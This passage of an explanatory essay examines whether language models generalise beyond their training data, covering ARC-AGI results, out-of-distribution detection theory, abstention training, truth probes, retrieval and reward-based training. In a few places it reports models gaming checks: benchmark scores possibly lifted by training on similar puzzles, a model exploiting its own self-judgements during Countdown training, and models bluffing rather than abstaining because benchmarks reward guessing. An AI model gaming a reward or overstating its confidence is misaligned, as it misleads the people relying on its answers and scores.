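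But the table doesn't show that size was responsible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same trained network, GPT-6 Astra, under different conditions. With the standard set-up, it scored 17.5 per cent at a low reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent at the highest. With an adapted set-up that let it keep its private reasoning between moves and summarised long histories, it scored 98 per cent even at the low setting.

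An earlier model had gained from the same kind of change. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the original set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Lost memory therefore caused many of the errors that had looked like a failure to cope with novelty.

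Small networks also did surprisingly well on the older puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one with only 7 million parameters that scored 45 per cent on the first test and 8 per cent on the second, where o3 scored 3 per cent. It was built for such puzzles and could do nothing else. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that larger models don't outperform smaller ones in proportion to their size. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the breakthrough on the first test to models that reason before answering, after years in which larger models and more text had brought little improvement.

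### Training for the format

Developers can prepare for the private puzzles without seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a developer asks a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. The private puzzles are then new but closely surrounded by training examples, so a model can solve them by interpolating between those examples.

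Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with the first two tests, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the right colours for ARC's numbers, but the prompt had included neither ARC's name nor any colours. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this material helped.

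GPT-5.6 got 92.5 per cent on the puzzles in the second test but only 7.8 per cent on the games in the third. Some of that gap came from the set-up, but with its memory restored GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. This rough comparison suggests that its skill at the puzzles didn't carry over in full to a new format.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make such preparation harder by giving the private games many rules that don't appear in the public ones. In an early trial, researchers built software around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three public games. The software raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another the score stayed at 0. Results on the public games therefore need particular caution. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 per cent on those games for GPT-5.6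 Sol in a more elaborate set-up, while a program that replays recorded human games gets 100 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on unpublished games. Its training may have included many similar games, but outsiders can't check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment, without separating their effects. Practice on similar games could teach a model what to expect, for example that later levels build on earlier ones, but the model still had to discover each unseen game's rules by playing. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, though this comparison may overstate its ability because the human testers had never seen such games before.

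So format training could explain much of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 and some, but probably not all, of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize describes Astra's results as progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the world.

### Marcus's response to recent results

While playing, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself notes in a compact notation of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. When it could run code, it wrote programs that modelled each game and searched for solutions. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus accepted reports that the model was a genuine advance and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that it relied on symbolic models of the world.

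He has a point, since symbols did help, as he had long predicted, and so did working memory and longer reasoning, which "pure scaling" leaves out. But a trained network produced those symbolic models itself, for games it hadn't seen, which counts against his claim that neural networks have no good way of acquiring sufficiently general abstractions.

Unsolved mathematical problems are another test, because their answers aren't in the training text. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of a conjecture from 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the proof as 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The models had learned from modern mathematics, so this differs from the transistor test. But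 the result was beyond anything in their data, so it is hard to maintain that networks can only fill in gaps between known answers.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the models for months. A month earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he wrote that OpenAI's mathematical results might be a step towards AGI, or might depend on Lean and machine-generated training data in a field where computers can check the answers. Both objections limit what we can conclude from the proofs about other subjects. They are also narrower than his original argument, which was about whether models can go beyond their training data at all.

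### Which errors remain

The evidence most weakens the frequency claim, that models are wrong on a large share of inputs beyond their data. The error rate on ARC-AGI-2 fell from 97 per cent for o3 to about 4 per cent for GPT-6.2. Even if format training explains much of this fall, the fall is far larger than the difference on SimpleQA that already counted against the claim.

Error rates can stay high when there is no rule to learn, as with the birthdays of people who never appear in the training text. Some errors also persist when there is a rule. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than earlier language models, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly between versions of the same problem. The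 paper appeared in January 2026, before the largest gains on the ARC games, so newer models may be more consistent.

More data and larger models do not affect the no-guarantee claim, because even a perfect fit to unlimited data may not determine how a model behaves outside that data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained small transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". They gave the models openings that never occur in such strings, such as "abaa". A model that had learned to keep the numbers equal should continue with "bb". The transformers kept the numbers equal in 43.7 per cent of cases.

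Reizinger and colleagues also trained two other sets of models, adding examples meant to encourage this behaviour in one set and discourage it in the other. All three sets reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the strange openings. Lowering the loss further couldn't have determined which behaviour the models learned, because openings that never occur contribute nothing to the loss. The 43.7 per cent figure came from the transformer's inductive bias.

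A perfect ARC score would not refute the existence claim either. The private set that ARC Prize uses for commercial models has 55 games, and a model can win all of them and still lose the next one. The scores also don't test the no-signal claim, because they record whether a model succeeded, not whether it could predict its own failures.

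## Whether a model can tell when it is outside its data

A model can avoid giving false answers to questions it can't answer by abstaining. If some internal signal distinguishes those questions, developers can train the model to abstain on them, so that a lawyer, for example, gets "I don't know" instead of an invented case. The no-signal claim is that no such signal exists.

A signal could indicate that an input is unlike the training data or that an answer is probably wrong, but these two conditions often don't coincide. In the materials tests, models did well on most compounds that contained an element missing from their training data, while GPT-2 got most sums wrong even at lengths it was trained on. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged those compounds needlessly and missed GPT-2's errors at those lengths.

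### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier usually gives each of K possible classes a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$P(\text{class } k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Here f_k(x) is the score of class k for input x. The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence, and a simple way to catch unfamiliar inputs is to reject any with low confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this can fail in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers brings a ReLU network's confidence in some class close to 100 per cent.

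This happens because each class's score in such a network eventually changes at its own constant rate in every direction, so the leading score pulls further ahead. Suppose two classes have scores of 2t and t at distance t from the origin. The confidence is about 73 per cent at t = 1, 99.3 per cent at t = 5 and 99.995 per cent at t = 10, even if all the training data lie close to the origin. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence.

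This theorem is good evidence for the no-signal claim, at least if the only signal is the network's stated confidence. But it applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. A language model's inputs are tokens from a fixed list, so they can't be scaled up without limit either.

The theorem also depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds to how close an input is to one training example. Far from all the examples, every score is near zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues made ordinary networks behave more like this by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers to them. The networks became less confident about noise and about unrelated collections of photographs,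 while their error rate on the original task stayed similar. Even without such training, a network's outputs often move towards an uninformed guess on unfamiliar photographs, as an earlier section described.

### Limits on any detector

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any detection method could work, not just rejecting inputs on which the model has low confidence. Their learner trains only on examples from one distribution. In use, an unknown share of its inputs comes from another distribution, and it has to flag those inputs and classify the rest. They call detection learnable if, for any two such distributions, enough training examples bring the learner's error rate as close as we like to the lowest its candidate rules allow.

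Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection isn't learnable if the distributions are unrestricted. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. When the same input could come from either, the best classification depends on how common out-of-distribution inputs are, which can't be learned from the training data.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose a detector has seen 1,000 of a million possible house sizes. Any other size could belong to an ordinary house that hasn't come up yet or to an input from outside the training distribution, and the examples fit both. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), has similar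 impossibility results for a milder test, which requires only that familiar inputs score higher than unfamiliar ones.

Like the no-free-lunch theorems, these results allow for every conceivable outsider. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is possible under fairly natural assumptions. One is that a gap separates outsiders from ordinary houses. Suppose every outsider differs in size from every possible ordinary house by more than 5 square metres. A detector that accepts any house within 5 square metres of a recorded sale and flags all the others will then never accept an outsider. It will flag some ordinary houses by mistake, but if their sizes run from 50 to 200 square metres, 1,200 sales are enough to bring the expected share of ordinary houses flagged below 1 per cent, however the sizes are distributed.

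If the range of sizes has no known limit, a detector can still succeed eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many sales it will need. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without a gap if either distribution is smooth enough. But if all we know is that the two distributions don't overlap, detection can be impossible no matter how many examples the learner collects.

A gap is plausible between X-rays and photographs of animals, but much less plausible between real and invented court cases, because an invented citation may differ from a real one by a single digit.

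Bowen Xu objects more generally that a detector is itself a learned model, so it will make mistakes on cases unlike its own training data. On this view, adding a detector only moves the problem from the model that writes the answers to the model that checks them. This is a good argument that no detector comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't show that detecting errors is as hard as avoiding them. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can reply "I don't know" to any question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to work out how confident to be. A detector can also be useful without being perfect, for example if it catches nine invented cases in ten.

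### Training a model to abstain

How a language model responds to an unfamiliar question seems to depend heavily on a small part of its training. After the first stage, developers fine-tune the model on example questions with good answers, some of which concern things it never learned. It can't work out the right answers to these questions, but it can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer usually goes with them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, called such an answer a "blind guess" and predicted that models would fall back on it for other unfamiliar questions.

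They tested this on Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions from a collection called TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they drew 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three versions:

- One version learned the correct answer to every training question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
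- Another learned to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions. On unfamiliar test questions, it increasingly gave the same reply.
- A control version learned just as many "I don't know" replies, but without any link to familiarity. How often it abstained didn't depend on how familiar the test question was.

The version that abstained selectively was not told which test questions were unfamiliar. Its replies still varied with familiarity, so something inside it must have varied with familiarity too. This is direct evidence against the claim that a model has no signal of when it is outside its data.

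Rewards had a similar effect. In another experiment, the model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question scored −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but increasingly abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. Whether it bluffed therefore depended on the rewards, although its knowledge came from the same first stage of training.

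The test questions came from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions, so these results show only that a model can recognise gaps in its knowledge when the questions are of a familiar kind. Kang and colleagues also found some support for Bowen Xu's objection. They trained models to judge whether an answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, the models increasingly classified unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. If they were all false, the models increasingly classified unfamiliar answers as false. So these models do guess outside their data, but developers can influence which way they guess, and a needless "I don't know" does a lawyer less harm than an invented case.

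### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

Researchers at Anthropic looked for the signal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in March 2025 in the company's online series, Transformer Circuits Thread. They study "features", patterns of internal activity that they can link to a concept. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Other features, which respond to people and topics the model knows about, switch them off.

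When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. For Michael Jordan, the known-name features suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-name features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affect whether the model answers.

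The same mechanism can produce a hallucination. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper he didn't write. The known-name features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, even though the model couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A model might make the same mistake about a famous judge if it knows the judge's name but not their cases.

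The signal can also be wrong when the model knows the answer. A post from August 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that when the model role-played as a child, its "I don't know" features became stronger on a question it could answer. The mechanism only partly explains why a model declines to answer. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity.

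Familiarity with a name is a narrow kind of signal. *At the Edge of Understanding*, whose small model learned from stories without typos, describes a broader one. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Unfamiliar inputs should need more features, or rarer ones, and the result should match the original activity less well. The researchers combine these signs in a score:

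$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here x is the model's internal activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data. The strength of feature i is z_i, and p_i is the share of training examples in which that feature is active. A feature active in half the examples adds nothing to the score, while a feature active in one example in a thousand adds about seven times its strength.

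The small model's activity needed nearly 30 per cent more features than usual when every word in a story had a typo. The researchers also found extra features in Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where typos in 5 per cent of the words lowered its accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. A signal was therefore present when the model's accuracy fell, but developers have to build a tool to detect it. Detecting the problem may not solve it, either. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent with the same share of typos, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected them.

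### Truth and falsehood in unfamiliar wording

Detecting that an answer is false would be more useful than detecting that a question is unfamiliar. To detect falsehood, researchers train probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. Probes often do this very well on simple statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes still work when the wording becomes less familiar.

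They took statements from four collections and added typos or stray punctuation, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. To measure how unfamiliar the results were, they used perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

where P is the probability that the model gave to each of the N tokens, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. For one family of models with public training data, the researchers confirmed that statements with higher perplexity contained rarer phrases.

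Haller and colleagues trained and tested more than 2,000 probes on ten models. Earlier studies had usually trained a probe on ordinary statements and then tested it on unusual ones, so a failure could have come from the probe rather than the model. Haller's team instead trained a new probe on each altered version of the statements. If even that probe couldn't separate true from false, the model's internal activity probably no longer separated them well.

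On the simplest statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC fell as perplexity rose in all four collections and with all three probing methods. It fell about as fast on exam questions the model answered correctly as on the full set. One kind of probe deteriorated fastest on the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. But another method, which asks the model directly whether a statement is true, became slightly more robust as model size increased.

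Unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. Translation lowered the AUC more than any other change but didn't measurably raise perplexity. Negation hardly affected either measure. Some topics with higher perplexity were more robust than familiar ones such as US history. Typos may also damage the statement itself, for example by changing a name, and then no system could fully recover the answer. Haller and colleagues accept that several of their changes are unnatural and would have preferred realistic paraphrases.

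Studies from 2026 give a mixed picture:

| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) | From one kind of truth to another, such as factual to ethical | Probes mostly still worked, but failed on lies that flatter the user |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) | Negated statements | Probes of some early layers got almost everything backwards; probes of middle layers worked well |
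| *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) | Paraphrased questions, in models fine-tuned on wrong answers | AUC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 |
| *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) | Medical questions in a different style or from a different exam | A change of style did little harm; a change of exam did much more |

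The medical study responds to Haller and colleagues. Its style result suggests that truth signals can hold up better under natural rewording than under typos. But the failure on a second medical exam is a problem for anyone who wants a lie detector, because most users' questions would involve a much bigger change than a new exam.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail even though the truth is still easy to recover from the model's activity, because the probe's training examples didn't distinguish the truth from the answer the prompt called for. That problem applies less to Haller and colleagues, who retrained their probes each time. Their results suggest that the signal does weaken, though an AUC doesn't show how the scores change. If the scores of true and false statements both move towards the middle, a developer can treat the uncertainty as a reason to abstain,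 but the signal gives no warning if false statements get scores as high as true ones.

### How often models abstain

A signal helps users only if it affects the model's answers. A direct test is to compare the questions a model declines to answer with those it answers. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA again on o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the two models discussed in the first section. They asked each question once unchanged and once with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

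| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note, 43 per cent of GPT-5-mini's answers were right. The note made it answer about 62 per cent more of the questions in the test, and only about 9 per cent of these extra answers were right (assuming its accuracy on the others didn't change). So it had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. This is much better evidence of a signal than the earlier comparison between two models, because the same model answers both times. Still, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave without the note were false.

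Part of the reason may be that developers have little incentive to train models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. The tenth gives very little credit.

They also tested four leading models in February 2026. The figures below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by about a point because of rounding. The last two columns show the results when each model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed.

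| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check works because a model that hasn't learned the answer to a question tends to give a different one when asked again. When OpenAI asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Armendariz counts random output among the causes of false answers, but here the randomness helps identify them. The check misses mistakes that a model makes consistently, and it discards some correct answers.

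The confidence that models state in words or numbers has been less reliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent in mid-2025. A model that gave 90 per cent confidence for every answer but got 20 per cent right would have an error of 70 per cent. Researchers are still looking for better ways to estimate uncertainty. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a new way to calculate how uncertainty about a network's parameters affects some of its predictions, but nobody has yet shown that it detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

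Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model what a mistake costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns nothing, then answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{L}{1+L}$$

which is 75 per cent for L = 3 and 90 per cent for L = 9. With one exception, the four models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, so they could adjust their caution to some extent. They didn't adjust it enough. At both penalties all four had negative scores without the check, which means that fewer than 75 per cent of their answers were right at L = 3 and fewer than 90 per cent at L = 9. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge their own limits better.

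## What access to ground truth changes

A model that detects its own uncertainty can abstain, but the right answer has to come from outside the model. Grounding is any channel through which facts outside the learned function correct or constrain its output, and Armendariz's second premise is that language models have no such channel.

### Learning from text alone

The best-known argument for something like this premise comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. The paper defines meaning as the link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to convey, and the training text contains only the words.

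Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. One day it cuts the cable and poses as one of the two, and it manages the small talk. Then a bear chases the other person, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to. When Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

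"Climbing towards NLU" argues that more text wouldn't help the octopus, because people keep running into new situations and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise, but it can also learn a rule that covers unlimited cases, as some of the networks in earlier sections did.

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run, and is then asked what a program will output. They think the code alone contains too little information for this. They concede that GitHub also contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, but add that developers would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them. This seems unnecessary, because if a line states that add(2, 3) should equal 5, the model has to predict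 the 5 like any other token. Over enough such lines, the best way to predict these results is to work out what the code does.

Text about the physical world can work the same way. Suppose the training data include a harbour's log of high tides. The next entry depends on the tide, so a model that predicts new entries well has learned something about tides without observing them directly. Text is second-hand evidence, but people rely on such evidence too, and most are right about their own birthdays even though they can't remember being born.

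The evidence in training text is only as reliable as the people who wrote it, and a model can't learn an unrecorded fact unless it follows from recorded ones. So the premise is about right if it means that nothing in text prediction separates true sentences from equally common false ones, but too strong if it means that training text carries no information about the facts.

Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than it may look. It is about meaning, and they warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true. They apply it only to systems trained solely on text prediction. Today's chatbots have had other training as well, so the argument doesn't apply to them and their successes don't refute it.

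### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a different complaint in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. For Sutton, knowledge is about what will happen if you do something. A learner predicts, acts, sees the result and corrects itself. He argues that a language model learns what a person said in some situation, but when it later generates its own text, it gets no feedback on whether that was the right thing to say. Sutton says "There's no ground truth", and so the model can't have prior knowledge either, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about what the truth is.

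Patel objected that a model in training predicts the next token and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. The harbour log is a counterexample, since its next entry records what the sea did. But a model that only reads the log can't try something and find out what follows, so it lacks much of what Sutton means by experience.

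Sutton has a stronger case about models in use, whose parameters usually stay fixed. A coding agent that runs its program and reads an error message will write a different program next time, so it does respond to surprises. But in the next conversation, it won't remember the lesson unless someone has saved it. Sutton expects this limitation to matter increasingly, because the world is too big for anyone to teach a model everything in advance. He estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

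Patel also pointed out that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after developers rewarded them for right answers. Sutton agreed that models can have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics consists of working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned."

That exception is a big one, and it isn't the only one. Developers now connect models to the facts in at least three ways:

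| Channel | What it corrects | What still depends on the learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, while the model answers | Missing or outdated facts and invented sources | What to search for, which passages to use and how to describe them |
| Rewards for checked answers, during training | The model's parameters, on tasks with a checker | Every later answer, including answers to questions that no checker covers |
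| Checks on the output, before anyone relies on it | Wrong answers, which the check rejects | Whether any of the attempts is right |

### Retrieved documents

In retrieval, the model or a program around it writes a search query, a search engine returns documents, and the program puts passages from them into the model's input before the model answers. The model can therefore use a court ruling from last week without new training.

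Wang and colleagues prove that looking things up can bring a model's error rate to zero. Their proof uses the oracle mentioned among the theorems on hallucination, which defines the right answer to every question, and the model outputs whatever the oracle returns. The model can't be wrong only because the proof assumes that the source is right by definition and that the model copies it perfectly. With web search, the source can be wrong and the model can make mistakes in copying it.

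Armendariz himself expects less from retrieval. He thinks it largely stops models from inventing sources but not from misdescribing real ones, because the learned function still produces the description. The measurements mostly support this view.

Invented items are the easier problem. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models label medical terms with codes from SNOMED, a standard medical vocabulary. Without retrieval, between 11 and 19 per cent of the codes didn't exist. With retrieval, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each produced a single non-existent code. (A real code for the wrong disease doesn't count as an error on this measure.)

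Web search also makes short factual questions much easier for models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1 per cent right on SimpleQA, where two small OpenAI models got less than a quarter right from memory. The 95.1 per cent score is close to the ceiling, because about 3 per cent of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores from separate sets of questions for memory and for search. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 per cent from memory and 73.2 per cent with search. Gemini 3 Pro did better from memory and gained less from search, scoring 76.4 and 83.8 per cent.

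Longer answers are harder to get right. The best-known figures for legal questions are now out of date. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which chatbots hallucinated on 58 to 88 per cent of questions about federal court cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) then tested commercial legal research tools that used retrieval and found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent.

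Fan and colleagues reused many of those legal questions, added questions on research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and let each conversation run for three turns. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support the claim. For programming, it counted the whole answer as hallucinated if it used a non-existent package or function.

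| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Opus and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source didn't support remained far more common, at 29.5 and 51.6 per cent. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers exist mainly as PDFs. Search made little difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers, possibly because many of the legal questions are bar exam problems, where the hard part is applying a rule, not finding it.

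These rates include true claims with the wrong citation, so they don't measure how often claims are false. Fan and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions, and their judge agreed with human annotators on only 88 per cent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The rates can't be compared with the 17 to 33 per cent for legal tools, because that study scored whole answers.

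Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models given relevant text still frequently add unsupported claims or contradict the text. Newer models seem to do better, at least on a narrow test. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked models for a figure that a long document didn't contain. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, never invented one in 204 questions. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 per cent.

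### Rewards for checked answers

Unlike retrieval, training with rewards changes the model's parameters. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or, for coding problems, runs the code against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like the successful ones. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this method central to recent breakthroughs in reasoning and names DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 models as examples.

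Training at this stage rewards correct answers rather than the likeliest next token, so a fluent wrong answer gets no reward. But the checker covers only the training tasks. On other tasks, the result depends on how the model generalises, and Sutton thinks nothing in the training method ensures that it generalises well. There is also nothing to reward if none of the model's attempts is right. This is why Patel sees imitation as a useful start, because a model that has learned from text gets some answers right, and rewards can then build on those.

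### What happens when the truth is missing

He and colleagues also ran a nearly controlled test of the second premise. They trained two versions of the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for matching the known answers. The other version never saw those answers. It answered each problem several times, and its most common answer was treated as correct.

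The mathematics of the second method is simple. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If training follows the reward as far as it can in one round, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, then 83, then 93 per cent. (Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.) Whether the answer is correct appears nowhere in the formula.

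At first, the model that voted on its own answers did as well on three competition tests as the one with the real answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while its votes became more unanimous. He and colleagues tried many settings and four other ways of rewarding confidence, and nearly all eventually failed. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding high overall probability led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition.

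They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of these confidence rewards. In 22 cases it became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three its answer changed, twice for the better and once for the worse.

Training on problems where the model's most common answer was mostly wrong could still correct its answers to other problems. It also improved competition scores when the training set had only 32 problems, almost all with a wrong most common answer. He and colleagues argue that training makes the model more confident in general, which helps wherever its most common answer is already right, and that so few problems change the model too little to ruin it. Confidence training therefore makes better use of the information already in the model without adding any facts, and it helps only where the model's confident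 answers already tend to be correct.

The external check can be a way of verifying answers rather than a list of them. In a game called Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Such an expression is hard to find but easy to check, so He and colleagues let the model judge its own attempts. Around training step 200, its judgements became less accurate as it learned to exploit them, but they recovered, and its real success rate kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from above 60 per cent to above 80. Whether a judgement was right depended on arithmetic, which the model could do well enough for its judgements to help.

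### Proofs that nobody had found

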